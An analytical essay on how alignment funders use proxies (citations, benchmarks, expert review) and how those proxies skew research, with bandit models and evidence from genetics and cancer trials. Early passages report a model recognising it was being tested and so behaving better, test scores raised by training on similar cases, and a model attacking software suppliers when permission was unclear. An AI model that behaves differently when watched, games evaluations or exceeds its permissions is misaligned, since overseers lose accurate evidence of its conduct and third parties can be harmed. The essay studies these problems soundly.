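Claude 3 Haiku, an older Anthropic model, refused 97.8 percent of test requests about self-harm and 95.1 percent of those involving hate or toxic content, so it failed about twice as often on hate and toxicity. Those requests are also nearly three times as common, which makes the expected frequency of failures about six times as high, roughly one query in 15,000 against one in 90,000. An allocator who compared two agendas by their raw refusal rates would miss most of that difference. Adjusting for how common the requests are still leaves out how much harm each answer does.

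This adjustment assumes that a model behaves in use as it does in the test, which is no longer a safe assumption for capable models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, often recognized that it was being tested, and its rate of misaligned behavior on one set of scenarios fell to zero. When Anthropic's researchers partly suppressed the model's internal representations of being tested, the rate rose to about 8 percent. The true rate is still unknown, because the suppression was incomplete and interfering with a model's internals can have side effects. But the rise shows that at least some of the fall to zero came from the model noticing the test. A funder who saw only the score of zero would have credited the whole fall to alignment work.

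Developers can also raise a score by training on material that resembles the test. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov and colleagues (2026) trained older Claude models on cases like those in one test, which improved the score on that test but not the results of separate audits. They also trained a model to advise people about ethical dilemmas. This cut the model's own misbehavior on a test of fictional dilemmas to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from facing a dilemma.

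This is Prentice's condition in practice. An allocator who sees equal gains from two agendas also needs to know how each agenda produced them. The audits make that possible here because they are a second measurement that training did not target. They are still proxies, and they would lose some of their value if developers began to train on them too.

Outside testers can play a similar part. UK AISI ran GPT-6 Astra in its own simulated environments and saw it take malicious actions, including attacks on suppliers of open-source software, in up to 12 percent of runs where it was unclear whether the internet was off limits. This doesn't contradict the score of zero in OpenAI's test, because the scenarios were different. But it means that a zero on one test of exceeding permission is weak evidence about the rate on another, even when both tests are meant to detect much the same fault in the same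 model. Drawing conclusions about transformative AI from such a score requires a much larger extrapolation.

### Expert opinion

Expert opinion plays some part in most funding decisions, because someone has to judge the proposals. The experts often have little evidence to judge them by. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), a large funder of AI safety research, asked applicants to its 2025 technical safety program to begin with a statement of about 300 words. At that stage there are no results to count, so reviewers have to rely mostly on their judgment of the idea and the applicant.

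Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how far such judgments agree. They built the test in order to find out whether AI models can judge safety research, but the data on the human judges are at least as interesting for a funder. The procedure had four steps:

1. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote 135 research proposals in response to 45 questions. Most of the questions came from real proposals by researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI for projects lasting four months.
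2. Ten safety researchers with between six months and four years of experience scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. Four of them read each proposal.
3. The four split into two pairs. Each pair discussed its disagreements, and then everyone could revise their scores.
4. Baig and colleagues kept 92 comparisons in which a researcher had strong confidence after the discussion and scored one proposal at least two points above the other.

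The reliability of a judgment was checked by comparing it with those of the two researchers in the other pair. This is a sensible precaution, because two people who have just discussed something tend to agree whether or not they have learned anything.

Before discussion, the researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better 53 percent of the time, when chance would give 50 percent. After discussion, they agreed 49 percent of the time. Agreement was clearly above chance only for judgments made with strong confidence after discussion, at 68 percent, and these were less than a fifth of the total. Baig and colleagues estimate 77 percent agreement on the final set of 92 comparisons. For 50 of these, another researcher had scored both proposals, which allows a more direct check, and agreement was 83 percent.

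The schedule gave the researchers about six minutes to read and score each proposal and another four to discuss it, so a funder who spends a day on a proposal might do better. Using transcripts of the discussions, Baig and colleagues attributed 17 percent of disagreements to one person misreading the proposal, 9 percent to one person not knowing of earlier work, 6 percent to confusing text, and 5 percent to uncertainty about how far a proposal had to answer its question. More time would presumably resolve many of these disagreements.

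Rereading would help less with the 23 percent of disagreements that came from different expectations, for instance about how well a technique will generalize or how future AI systems will behave. These were in effect disagreements about the link between the research and its payoff, which rereading cannot establish. Another 21 percent came from researchers giving different weights to importance, novelty and tractability.

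### Agreement and accuracy

The 77 percent in the *TASTE* paper is the experts' accuracy at predicting what other experts prefer. Readers could easily mistake it for accuracy at predicting payoffs, since the paper uses the phrase "expert human performance", but none of the proposals in the test has a known payoff.

Agreement does put limits on accuracy, but they are wide. Assume that one proposal in each pair really is better. When two experts agree, both are right or both are wrong, and when they disagree, exactly one of them is right. If they agree on a share A of the pairs, then

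(1 − A)/2 ≤ their average accuracy ≤ (1 + A)/2

| Judgments compared | Agreement | Average accuracy could be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All, before discussion | 53% | 23.5% to 76.5% |
| All, after discussion | 49% | 25.5% to 74.5% |
| Strong confidence, before discussion | 59% | 20.5% to 79.5% |
| Strong confidence, after discussion | 68% | 16% to 84% |
| The final 92 comparisons | 77% | 11.5% to 88.5% |

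Filtering for agreement raises the highest accuracy the experts could have and lowers the lowest by the same amount. The remaining judgments could be very good or share a mistake, and the agreement figure would be the same either way. Low agreement is therefore more useful, because it rules out high accuracy for the experts as a group, whatever the right answers are. At 53 percent agreement, they must on average be wrong about nearly a quarter of the pairs or more.

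It seems fair to expect experienced researchers to do better than the lower limit. But they could still share a mistake, because all ten came from either MATS, a training fellowship, or Constellation, a research center. People who learned the subject from the same colleagues may have picked up the same assumptions about which problems matter. Funders who find new reviewers by asking existing ones for names would have the same problem, and their reviewers would agree with each other more as a result.

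### What reviewers' scores predict

In other fields, researchers have been able to compare reviewers' scores with the later results of the research. Li and Agha (2015), in *Big names or big ideas*, followed more than 130,000 research grants that the NIH awarded between 1980 and 2008. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations, 7 percent fewer publications and 14 percent fewer patents building on the work. The relationship held after they adjusted for the applicant's record and institution, so the reviewers were apparently judging something in the proposals beyond the applicant's reputation.

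Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reached a more discouraging conclusion from the same data in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*. They looked only at the 102,740 grants that scored in the best 20 percent and found that the scores did little to separate the more productive grants from the less productive ones.

The two findings are compatible. Reviewers can tell a strong proposal from a weak one but not the best from the very good, and a funder that can afford only one application in ten has to choose among the very good. An alignment funder might reasonably use reviewers to reject the bottom half of applications and put much less weight on how they rank the top few.

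Even the more encouraging result shows only that one proxy predicts some others, namely citations, publications and patents. If citations undervalue novel work in its early years, reviewers who predict early citations well will undervalue it too. NIH reviewers can also learn from past grants in their fields that visibly succeeded or failed. Alignment reviewers have much less of this experience, so there is little reason to think they would do as well.

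### AI models as reviewers

Scarce expert judgment may be hard to supplement with AI. Baig and colleagues tested AI models on the 92 comparisons in *TASTE*, and the best, Claude Fable 5, matched the experts' choices 60 percent of the time. Chance could explain the other models' scores, including those of Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few comparisons, each score has a margin of error of about ten points, so the order of the models means little, but strength on the general tests did not carry over to this one.

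Some of the errors had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to how directly a proposal answered its question, though they were instructed not to. Fable 5 scored 69 percent on the 74 comparisons between proposals that answered different questions, which implies that it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy on those 18 rose by 17 points. A funder could fix such faults fairly cheaply.

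The comparison also slightly favors the humans. Their figure includes only judgments they felt sure of after talking to a colleague, while the models had no discussion. Fable 5 improved from 48 to 60 percent when it had more time to reason, which suggests that a model with more help could score higher.

Models do far better when the quality of a decision can be measured by its result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave AI models and human experts the same eight research problems. They designed experiments, a separate AI system ran them, and they used the results to decide what to try next. Each participant was scored by how much computing power it needed to reach a given result. The best human attempt needed 2.3 times as much as the best model, Opus 5.5, though the margin of error runs from 1.15 to 4.37. Each Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as a human attempt.

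The evaluation group METR found a similar divide in November 2026, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models kept improving at tasks with checkable answers, but when METR had them design new tests of AI systems, its staff considered none of the tests useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

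One explanation is that AI companies can train models on problems with checkable answers and have much less training material for other problems. But in *TasteVal* a good decision led to a better result, whereas *TASTE* and METR's tasks used human experts' opinions as the standard. A model that disagrees with the experts might be worse than they are or might be right where they are wrong, and without payoffs nobody can tell which. A low score on *TASTE* is therefore a good reason not to replace these particular reviewers with a model, but weaker evidence about the model's judgment of what will matter. The faults that Baig and colleagues traced, such as sensitivity to the order of the proposals, make it more likely that current models are worse than the experts.

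### Comparing the three

The entries below are rough judgments from the evidence so far.

| | Papers and citations | Benchmarks | Expert opinion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speed | months for a paper, a year or more for citations | hours or days once the test exists | minutes to weeks |
| Noise | high, because prestige and computing power also affect citations | lower, since anyone can repeat a test, though wording and random variation still change scores | high; agreement was close to chance before filtering |
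| Ease of gaming | moderate; researchers can split up results or follow fashion | high, by training on similar cases, or without anyone intending it if the model recognizes the test | moderate; applicants can write what they think reviewers like |
| Coverage of conceptual work | partial and slow | very little | the widest, but with almost no check on whether it is right |
| Known link to something later | early citations undervalue novel work | good for some methods and absent for others | scores separate strong grants from weak ones, but not the best from the very good |

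Benchmarks are the hardest of these proxies to extend to conceptual work. *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) distinguishes safety problems with a numeric, easily verifiable output, such as how well a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards, from problems that are much harder to put in that form, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Answering that last question would come close to linking today's results to the payoff. People also have to decide which numbers are worth raising, because a benchmark can't settle that.

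Conceptual agendas therefore depend mostly on expert opinion, and there is less evidence about how well experts judge them than there may seem to be. All the proposals in *TASTE* were for empirical projects, in which researchers would run experiments on existing models. If experts barely agree about those after a quick reading, they may well agree even less about an argument that nobody can test yet. Baig and colleagues point to separate work in which experts rated conceptual arguments, so a funder can collect such ratings, but how informative they are is a separate question.

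Consulting all three proxies cancels out their errors only to the extent that the errors are independent, and often they aren't, because reviewers read papers and papers report benchmark scores. Suppose a funder starts at even odds on whether an agenda is valuable, and each favorable signal is twice as likely if the agenda is valuable as if it isn't. Three independent signals would raise the odds to 8 to 1, a probability of 89 percent. If the paper and the review both just reflect one good benchmark score, the funder has only one signal, and the probability should be 67 percent. Conversely, a funder may underrate an agenda with no benchmark, because it can lack the score, the quick paper and the confident review all for that one reason.

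## How proxies shift exploration toward measurable agendas

Suppose an allocator must choose between a measurable agenda, M, and one that is hard to measure, H. A proxy can favor M because it captures more of M's payoff, because it is less noisy for M, or because researchers move toward whatever it rewards. These three effects need separate calculations because preferring M is only sometimes a mistake. All numbers for M and H are invented.

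### When the proxy captures less of one agenda

Let each round spent on M have a true payoff of 0.5, and each round spent on H a true payoff of 1.0. The proxy captures 90 percent of M's payoff but only 30 percent of H's, so the average readings are

M: 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45

H: 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30

An allocator who treats the readings as payoffs will settle on M and lose 0.5 a round, or 5 over ten rounds, and more data makes this worse. The table assumes that single readings have a standard deviation of 0.5.

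| Readings of each agenda | Chance that M looks better on the raw readings | Chance that H looks better if the allocator knows the two percentages and corrects for them |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 58% | 61% |
| 10 | 75% | 82% |
| 50 | 93% | 98% |
| 200 | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Tossing a coin every round would lose only 0.25 a round on average, so an allocator with plenty of data does worse than chance. A good bandit algorithm doesn't help, because it finds the arm with the highest proxy readings more efficiently. Its regret measured in proxy points would grow slowly, in line with the theorems, but its regret in true payoff would grow in proportion to T.

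H looks better than M only if it is worth more than three times as much, so the allocator wrongly favors M when H is worth between one and three times as much. Outside that range, the bias does no harm.

The last column corrects each average by dividing it by the share that the proxy captures, which gives 0.45/0.9 = 0.5 for M and 0.30/0.3 = 1.0 for H. Division also magnifies the noise, to a standard deviation of 0.56 for M and 1.67 for H. An allocator who knew the shares would therefore still have noisier evidence about H than about M, but could offset the noise by taking more readings. But nobody can estimate the shares without seeing some true payoffs.

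The shares may also depend on past funding. *On Mitigating Affinity Bias through Bandits with Evolving Biased Feedback* (Faw, Caramanis and Hoffmann, 2025) models hiring as a bandit problem in which the learner never sees a true reward. Each arm is a group of people with similar traits. New hires join the hiring committee and tend to overrate people like themselves, so a group's average rating is its true value multiplied by a weight that rises with its share of past hires. Faw and colleagues proved that the optimism rule's regret can grow in proportion to T, even with two arms, because a weaker arm that looks good early gets more pulls, which make it look even better.

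Research funding could have a similar loop, since funded researchers go on to review proposals, write benchmarks and cite one another. Suppose the weight equals an agenda's share of past grants. If M has received seven of ten grants, its rating is 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and H's is 0.3 × 1.0 = 0.30. M rates higher than H whenever it has received more than two-thirds of the grants.

Faw and colleagues found that successive elimination, the rule that performed well under delay, also works here, even if the learner doesn't know the weights. It gives all surviving arms equal shares of the pulls, which keeps the weights nearly equal, so the ratings are in the right order. The weights also shrink the differences between ratings, so the learner needs more pulls. With eight agendas and the weights above, each difference is an eighth of its true size. But equal shares would not help in the original example,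 where the proxy misses 70 percent of H's payoff however the allocator divides the grants.

### When the proxy is noisier for one agenda

Now suppose the proxy is right on average for both agendas but noisier for H. The allocator's prior for each agenda's payoff is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A reading is the true payoff plus noise, and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 for M and 3 for H. The allocator can take one reading of one agenda and must then choose between that agenda and a known option worth 0.

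Write τ for the standard deviation of the allocator's beliefs and σ for that of the noise. Bayes' rule gives

new estimate = reading × τ² / (τ² + σ²)

A reading of 1 would raise the estimate for M to 0.8, but the estimate for H only to 0.1. Beforehand, the allocator doesn't know what the new estimate will be, but it has a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation

s = τ² / √(τ² + σ²)

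The allocator will choose the agenda if the new estimate is positive and the known option otherwise. On average, that choice is worth the mean of a normal quantity whose negative values count as zero:

value of one look = s / √(2π) ≈ 0.4 × s

| Agenda | τ | σ | s | Value of one look |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M | 1 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.36 |
| H | 1 | 3 | 0.32 | 0.13 |
| H, with more at stake | 2 | 3 | 1.11 | 0.44 |

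So even an unbiased allocator should look at M first. A perfect reading would be worth 0.40, and one reading of M gets most of that. Learning as much from H would take 36 readings, because its noise is six times larger and averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the number of readings.

The order reverses in the last row. If the allocator thinks H could turn out very good or very bad, even a noisy observation of H is worth more than a clear observation of M. At these noise levels, this happens once the standard deviation of the allocator's beliefs about H exceeds about 1.76.

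If H's standard deviation is 1, the allocator may still prefer M only briefly. One look at M reduces the standard deviation of the allocator's beliefs about M to 0.45. If the estimate is still near 0, a second look at M is worth 0.12, slightly less than a first look at H.

Suppose instead that M does well, and observing it raises its estimate to 0.5, which we treat as settled. H's estimate now has to exceed 0.5 instead of 0, and one noisy observation will rarely raise it that far.

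| Looks at H before choosing | Total value | Average value per look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.008 | 0.008 |
| 2 | 0.025 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 0.056 | 0.014 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.011 |

Four observations are together worth about seven times as much as one. A funder who evaluates each small grant to H separately will keep finding that it almost certainly wouldn't change any decision, and so will never fund the series of grants that might.

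*Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020) describes this pattern as an S-curve and compares it to judging a baseball player after one at bat. It recommends finding the number of repetitions with the highest average value per experiment and using that average to compare options. For H, the best number is three or four, which gives an average nearly twice the value of a single experiment.

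Frazier and Powell show in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information* that when there are many identical options, it is often better to ignore some completely than to spread the looks evenly. With four agendas like H and four looks available, one look at each is worth at most 4 × 0.008, or about 0.03, while four looks at one of them are worth 0.056. An allocator that ignores a hard-to-measure agenda is therefore not necessarily making a mistake, though one that ignores all four might be.

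A short horizon also favors M. In the version of the calculation for someone who cares about results along the way, the score of an experiment is

expected payoff now + rounds left × value of one look

With nine rounds left, learning from a first look is worth about 3.2 for M and 1.1 for H. Both values fall to zero by the last round. But an agenda that needs four looks before it can change a decision stops being worth exploring sooner, because three remaining rounds are too few to complete the looks, let alone act on them.

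Standard bandit rules lack this preference for clear evidence. In *Information Directed Sampling and Bandits with Heteroscedastic Noise*, Kirschner and Krause (2018) imagine that every action comes in a quiet version and a noisy one with the same payoff. The quiet version is plainly better, but the optimism rule and Thompson sampling give a learner no reason to prefer it. Information-directed sampling, which weighs regret against information gained, does favor the quiet version.

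However, that rule can go too far the other way. One measure of information that Kirschner and Krause use, ln(1 + τ²/σ²), reflects how much the allocator learns about an agenda, whether or not that would change a decision. It is 1.61 for a look at M and 0.11 for a look at H. Doubling the standard deviation of the beliefs about H raises its figure only to 0.37, although the look at H is then worth more to the allocator than the look at M.

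### When researchers follow the score

The analysis so far has assumed that researchers work the same way whatever their scores, but in practice they know what funders count. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* says that scientists naturally gravitate toward the easiest experiments. A funder who rewards measurable results gives them another reason to do so.

With the payoffs of 0.5 and 1.0 from the first example, ten research groups start out evenly divided between H and M. Two of them then move from H to M because M's results win grants.

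| | Five groups on each | Seven on M, three on H |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Total proxy reading | 3.75 | 4.05 |
| Total true payoff | 7.5 | 6.5 |

The proxy total has gone up, so the funder will probably think the policy is working. The shift might not be visible in the budget, because a group can keep its H grant and spend more of its time on the parts of H that produce scores.

Given this response, a funder has to decide how strongly to reward measured results. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) answer a general version of this question in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. In their first example, paying teachers for their students' test scores encourages them to teach basic skills, but may leave less time for fostering curiosity and creative thinking, which the tests don't cover.

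In their model, a worker divides effort among several tasks at some personal cost. The employer benefits from all the work but has only a noisy score to go by, and offers

pay = fixed wage + bonus × score

The worker chooses whatever division of effort gives the best pay after allowing for the cost of effort and the risk of a bad score. The employer sets the bonus with that response in mind. If M has a score and H doesn't, and the researcher would do some work on H anyway, the best bonus is

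(value of M work − displacement × value of H work) / (1 + risk term)

Each value is how much one more unit of effort would add to the employer's benefit. Displacement is how much H work the researcher gives up for each extra unit of M work. The risk term is larger when the score is noisier or the researcher is more averse to risk. It is zero for a researcher who doesn't mind risk, and the best bonus is then 0.5 − displacement, given the payoffs of M and H.

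| H work displaced by one unit of M work | Best bonus for M |
| --- | --- |
| −0.5 (M work makes H work easier) | 1.0 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.25 |

If each month on M takes half a month away from H, M's results should earn no reward, even though M is valuable and its score may be perfectly accurate. If it takes away more than that, the funder would ideally penalize them. The first row matters too, because some measurable work helps with the rest. For example, tools built for an interpretability benchmark might speed up a project that has no benchmark.

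Holmstrom and Milgrom prove a stronger result for cases where the unmeasured task is indispensable. In their example, a homeowner hires a remodeling contractor and can easily check whether the job finished on time, but can't measure courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, and the contractor can shift effort freely between the two parts, the best contract is a fixed fee with no bonus for timeliness, even if the contractor doesn't mind risk. With any bonus, an hour on the measured part pays better than an hour on the rest, so the contractor spends every hour there and the job ends up worthless. With a fixed fee, the contractor is willing to do some work anyway and doesn't care how to divide it, so the homeowner can ask for a sensible mix.

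The result depends heavily on that last assumption, and many researchers do care how they divide their time. One who believes in H may ignore a modest bonus for M, and one who prefers M may keep working on it even on a fixed salary. The result is best read as a warning about strong rewards for partial measures.

Some evidence for the model comes from outside research. Holmstrom and Milgrom report that fast-food chains such as McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the others. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of extra sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no explicit bonus for sales or profit, though the restaurants were otherwise very similar. The model accounts for the difference in incentives, because a sales bonus would give managers a reason to neglect the long-term value of a business they don't own.

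In the model, an employer who can separate the tasks does better by giving the measurable ones to one worker, with strong bonuses, and the hard-to-measure ones to another, with weak bonuses or none. A funder could similarly pay M groups for results and give H groups steady support. H and M would then no longer compete for the same person's time, but people could still leave H for M, as the two groups did in the example. To prevent that, a career in H would have to be about as attractive as one in M.

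### When the allocator is optimistic

An allocator who keeps track of what the proxy might be missing can end up favoring H instead. *The Multi-fidelity Multi-armed Bandit* (2016) extends the optimism rule to cheap, biased approximations of a reward, such as the response to an advertisement that runs only briefly. In a later version of the problem, Lu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Bias*, use this upper limit for each arm:

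highest plausible payoff = average proxy reading + margin for noise + mismatch bound

The mismatch bound is the largest possible difference between the average reading and the true payoff. When the bound is included, a low reading alone doesn't rule out an arm.

Suppose the allocator thinks the readings could be off by up to 0.1 for M and 0.8 for H. After many rounds the margins for noise are negligible, and the upper limits are 0.45 + 0.1 = 0.55 for M and 0.30 + 0.8 = 1.10 for H. An optimistic allocator funds H in every round, which is the right choice if H is worth 1.0. But H could also be worth −0.5, which is within 0.8 of its reading. The allocator would then lose 1.0 a round compared with funding M, and could not tell this from the readings.

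Unequal noise has a similar effect on this allocator. In the earlier example, one look reduces the standard deviation of the beliefs about M from 1 to 0.45, and of those about H only to 0.95. Suppose the allocator ranks agendas by estimate plus a multiple of that standard deviation, and both estimates stay near 0. Over ten rounds, M gets one round and H gets nine. If some of H's error is the same in every reading, its uncertainty never goes away. A repeated error with a standard deviation of 2 would keep the figure for H above 0.89 however many readings the allocator took. (Thompson sampling would divide the rounds about evenly here, since a random draw from the beliefs about H is as likely to fall below the draw for M as above it.)

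Whether the proxy shifts effort toward M or H therefore depends on how the allocator makes decisions and on whether the proxy can err in both directions or only miss part of the payoff. The table uses the same readings and mismatch bounds as before.

| How the allocator chooses | If the proxy can err either way | If the proxy can only read too low |
| --- | --- | --- |
| By the raw reading | M (0.45 against 0.30) | M (0.45 against 0.30) |
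| By the highest possible payoff | H (1.10 against 0.55) | H (1.10 against 0.55) |
| By the lowest possible payoff | M (0.35 against −0.50) | M (0.45 against 0.30) |
| By the middle of the range | M (0.45 against 0.30) | H (0.70 against 0.50) |
| By the smallest worst-case loss | M (0.75 against 1.05) | H (0.25 against 0.65) |

An allocator who takes the middle of the range, or tries to limit the worst loss, should favor H only if its hidden effects are mostly good. The dispute over RLHF suggests that assuming this would be risky for alignment.

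Optimism corrects itself in ordinary bandit problems. It still does in the model that Lu and colleagues study, because the proxy can improve with use, as an AI judge might when people calibrate it, and because the learner can also observe the true reward at a higher cost. Their learner keeps using the proxy while the mismatch bound is likely to shrink enough to justify doing so, and otherwise observes the true reward. In the example, an optimistic learner would drop H once H's mismatch bound fell below 0.25, because H's limit would then be below M's 0.55.

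An alignment allocator can't obtain true payoffs and has to guess the mismatch bound, which Lu and colleagues assume the learner knows. H's bound could shrink if its researchers found better ways to measure their progress. Unless they do, no result could change an optimistic allocator's choice of H, so that choice is closer to a permanent bet than to exploration. The allocator would need a reason other than the readings to make that bet.

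### Telling a good reason from a mistake

Two allocators might both spend their early rounds on M, one because M's results are easier to learn from and the other because M's readings are higher, but they would respond differently to new information. If the first learns that H could matter twice as much as anyone had thought, for better or worse, measuring H becomes worth more to it than measuring M. The second would continue with M because it has no new reading of H. The first also has less reason to measure M once M's value is fairly clear, whereas the second becomes more confident in M with every reading, as in the first example.

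Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Impatient Bandits*, built a recommendation system that keeps the proxy separate from the payoff in this way. Spotify wanted to recommend new podcasts that people would still be listening to two months later. Clicks are quick to measure but only loosely related to that goal, and waiting 60 days for each result would have been slow. The system uses each day's listening to update its estimate of the 60-day result and its uncertainty about that estimate, then chooses recommendations by Thompson sampling. A podcast with a weak first week can still get recommendations if its 60-day result remains uncertain enough. The method did better than either optimizing short-term proxies or waiting for the full results.

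The podcast model used the complete listening records of older podcasts to learn how much uncertainty to keep. An alignment allocator has no finished cases like these and would have to set the uncertainty, H, by judgment. If H is too low, the allocator goes back to treating the proxy as the payoff.

Remaining uncertainty is also a reason to investigate an agenda further. For Lee and Kosorok, whether a true outcome is worth observing depends on how much it matters to the choice multiplied by how uncertain it still is after the proxy, so it isn't worth observing if either is zero. Suppose M and H matter equally to the decision and one look at each has left standard deviations of 0.45 and 0.95. An allocator who can check real effects, for example by auditing methods already in use, should then check H about twice as often as M. In their simulations, regret was higher when the learner ignored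 either factor.

Research can shift toward easily measured areas even without a bad proxy. *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* (Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues, 2024) describes a shift that arises with accurate data because each researcher leaves the costly exploration to others. A grant to M yields some true payoff and some information, but the information is valuable only if it could change a later decision. In the last round before transformative AI there is no later decision, so an allocator who still prefers M needs grounds for thinking that it has a higher true payoff than H.

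## Evidence that measurability steers research

The calculations for M and H show how proxies could shift research, but not whether they do. The best evidence comes from genetics and medicine, where decades of records show what researchers tried and what they found. The evidence from alignment is newer and more open to dispute.

### A decent project that crowds out better ones

Hoelzemann and colleagues model several researchers who choose among projects in two periods. Each project has a low, medium or high value, which nobody knows until somebody tries it. Whoever tries a new project takes the risk, but everyone sees the result, and in the second period anyone can switch to that project and receive its full value.

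One numerical example has five researchers and five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of being worth 0, a 10 percent chance of being worth 6 and a 20 percent chance of being worth 15. If the researchers know nothing more, each tries a different project in the first period, and they all move to the best one in the second. Each can expect a total of about 14.6, and there is a 67 percent chance that at least one of them finds a project worth 15.

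Now suppose everyone learns at the start that one project is worth 6. An untried project is worth 3.6 on average, so

cost of trying one = 6 − 3.6 = 2.4

gain to the person who tries it = 0.2 × (15 − 6) = 1.8

Accurate information has left all five worse off because none of them explores. They all take the known project twice, for 12 each, and have no chance of finding anything better.

The reason is free-riding. All five researchers would benefit from a discovery, so one person's exploration is worth 5 × 1.8 = 9 to the group, but that person counts only their own 1.8. A single funder who paid all five would weigh the full 9 against the loss of 2.4, send four researchers to the untried projects, and expect a total of about 77 instead of 60. The result therefore doesn't carry over directly to a funder who controls all the research. It fits alignment better to the extent that several funders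 and companies read one another's results and each would rather somebody else took the risk.

With the other values in the example fixed, the information does harm only if a project's chance of being worth 15 is between about 14 and 22 percent. Below that range the group is better off settling for 6, and above it people explore for their own benefit.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in an online experiment with 180 participants. Groups of five looked for gems behind five mountains, where topazes were common and worth little, rubies were worth more, and diamonds the most. Revealing a ruby at the start cut group payoffs by about 5 percent compared with revealing nothing. The share of unknown mountains that players explored fell by 38.6 percentage points, and in rounds that contained a diamond, they were 56 percent less likely to find one. Revealing a topaz made no detectable difference,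 while revealing a diamond raised payoffs greatly.

The loss in payoffs was small because a ruby is a decent prize. An alignment funder who thinks most of the value lies in a few breakthroughs should give the 56 percent figure more weight than the loss in payoffs.

Competition weakened the effect. When a mountain paid nothing after more than three players had chosen it, revealing a ruby no longer lowered payoffs, though players still explored less. When only one player could profit from each mountain, the effect disappeared. Science is usually closer to the first version of the game, since latecomers to a topic still get much of the credit. Hoelzemann and colleagues cite an estimate that follow-on projects receive about 79 percent as many citations as similar projects that came first.

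They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. In 1982 a study found a moderate link between Tangier disease, a rare cholesterol disorder, and a gene called APOA1. Researchers concentrated on that gene and didn't find the real cause, a different gene, until 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, a colon disease, produced only weak leads, so researchers searched more widely. They found its cause in 1991, eight years earlier, although a similar number of papers had been published on each disease.

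In a study of 3,864 diseases, Hoelzemann and colleagues found that those with a promising but second-rate gene discovered before 2000 were 16 percentage points less likely to have a major breakthrough afterwards than those with only weak early leads. Breakthroughs were delayed by an average of 2.8 years, on top of a typical wait of about 20. Diseases with good early leads may differ from the rest in other ways, so the study also used near-random variation in which genes were investigated first. Researchers tend to start with genes that humans share with mice because they are cheaper to study, whether or not they matter for a given disease. The analysis based on this variation confirmed the result.

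The gene study's outcome measure is itself a proxy built from the literature, a weakness the laboratory game avoids. The study ranks a gene's value by a score that partly reflects how many sources support the gene's link to the disease. The score rises with patents and approved drugs, which is some reassurance. Hoelzemann and colleagues expect biased or imprecise early data to do more harm than the accurate data in their model, and alignment proxies are probably both biased and imprecise.

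### Cancer trials and the wait for results

Slow feedback can shift research even when everyone agrees on what counts as success. Drug companies usually have to show that a cancer drug helps patients live longer. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2013) compares two prostate cancer trials that showed longer survival. A private company paid for the trial in advanced cancer, which took 3 years. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the trial in early cancer, which took 18 years because those patients live much longer.

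Budish and colleagues counted cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 and found that companies and public funders had run far more trials for patients expected to die soon.

| Patients | Five-year survival | Clinical trials |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recurrent cancer | very low | more than 17,000 |
| Metastatic cancer (spread to other organs) | about 10% | nearly 12,000 |
| Localized cancer (still in one place) | about 70% | just over 6,000 |
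| People without cancer, to prevent it | – | fewer than 500 |

These counts alone don't show a distortion. Late-stage cancers might offer better scientific opportunities, and anyone would prefer a result in 3 years to the same result in 18. To address the first possibility, Budish and colleagues looked at cancers for which companies may use a surrogate endpoint instead of survival, so trials don't have to last as long as the patients live. Among these cancers, longer survival did not go with less research. To address the second, they compared funders and found that public funders also favored shorter trials, but private funders did so significantly more.

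Patents are one likely reason. A US patent lasts 20 years, and companies usually file at discovery, so an 18-year trial leaves at most 2 years of protected sales and a 3-year trial leaves at most 17. Corporate impatience may be another reason, and the study can't separate the two. Budish and colleagues estimate that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the long wait for trial results. That estimate depends on how much extra research shorter trials would have attracted and how much longer patients would have lived as a result.

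The drug companies chose short trials because those paid. They understood what long trials were worth to patients, so a misleading proxy doesn't explain their choice. Alignment researchers don't have patents at stake, but someone on a two-year grant usually needs results before applying for another. A funder who fully understands the value of slow work can still get little of it if applicants expect renewals to depend on early results.

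Surrogate endpoints also show that a new proxy can draw research to neglected long-term work. All six cancer-prevention drugs approved at the time had relied on either a surrogate or publicly funded trials. But this helps only if the surrogate is valid, and heart patients died in CAST because doctors had trusted an invalid one.

### Alignment failures with benchmarks

Some alignment researchers say that measurability influenced what they worked on. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, tested whether AI agents could do alignment research by asking them to fix ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence) and obeying instructions hidden in a document. The researchers chose this kind of problem partly because many of the failures already had public benchmarks. They contrast these problems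 with scalable oversight and with getting a model to reveal what it knows, where success is harder to judge. They also chose this work because human time still limits it and because it is fairly safe to automate.

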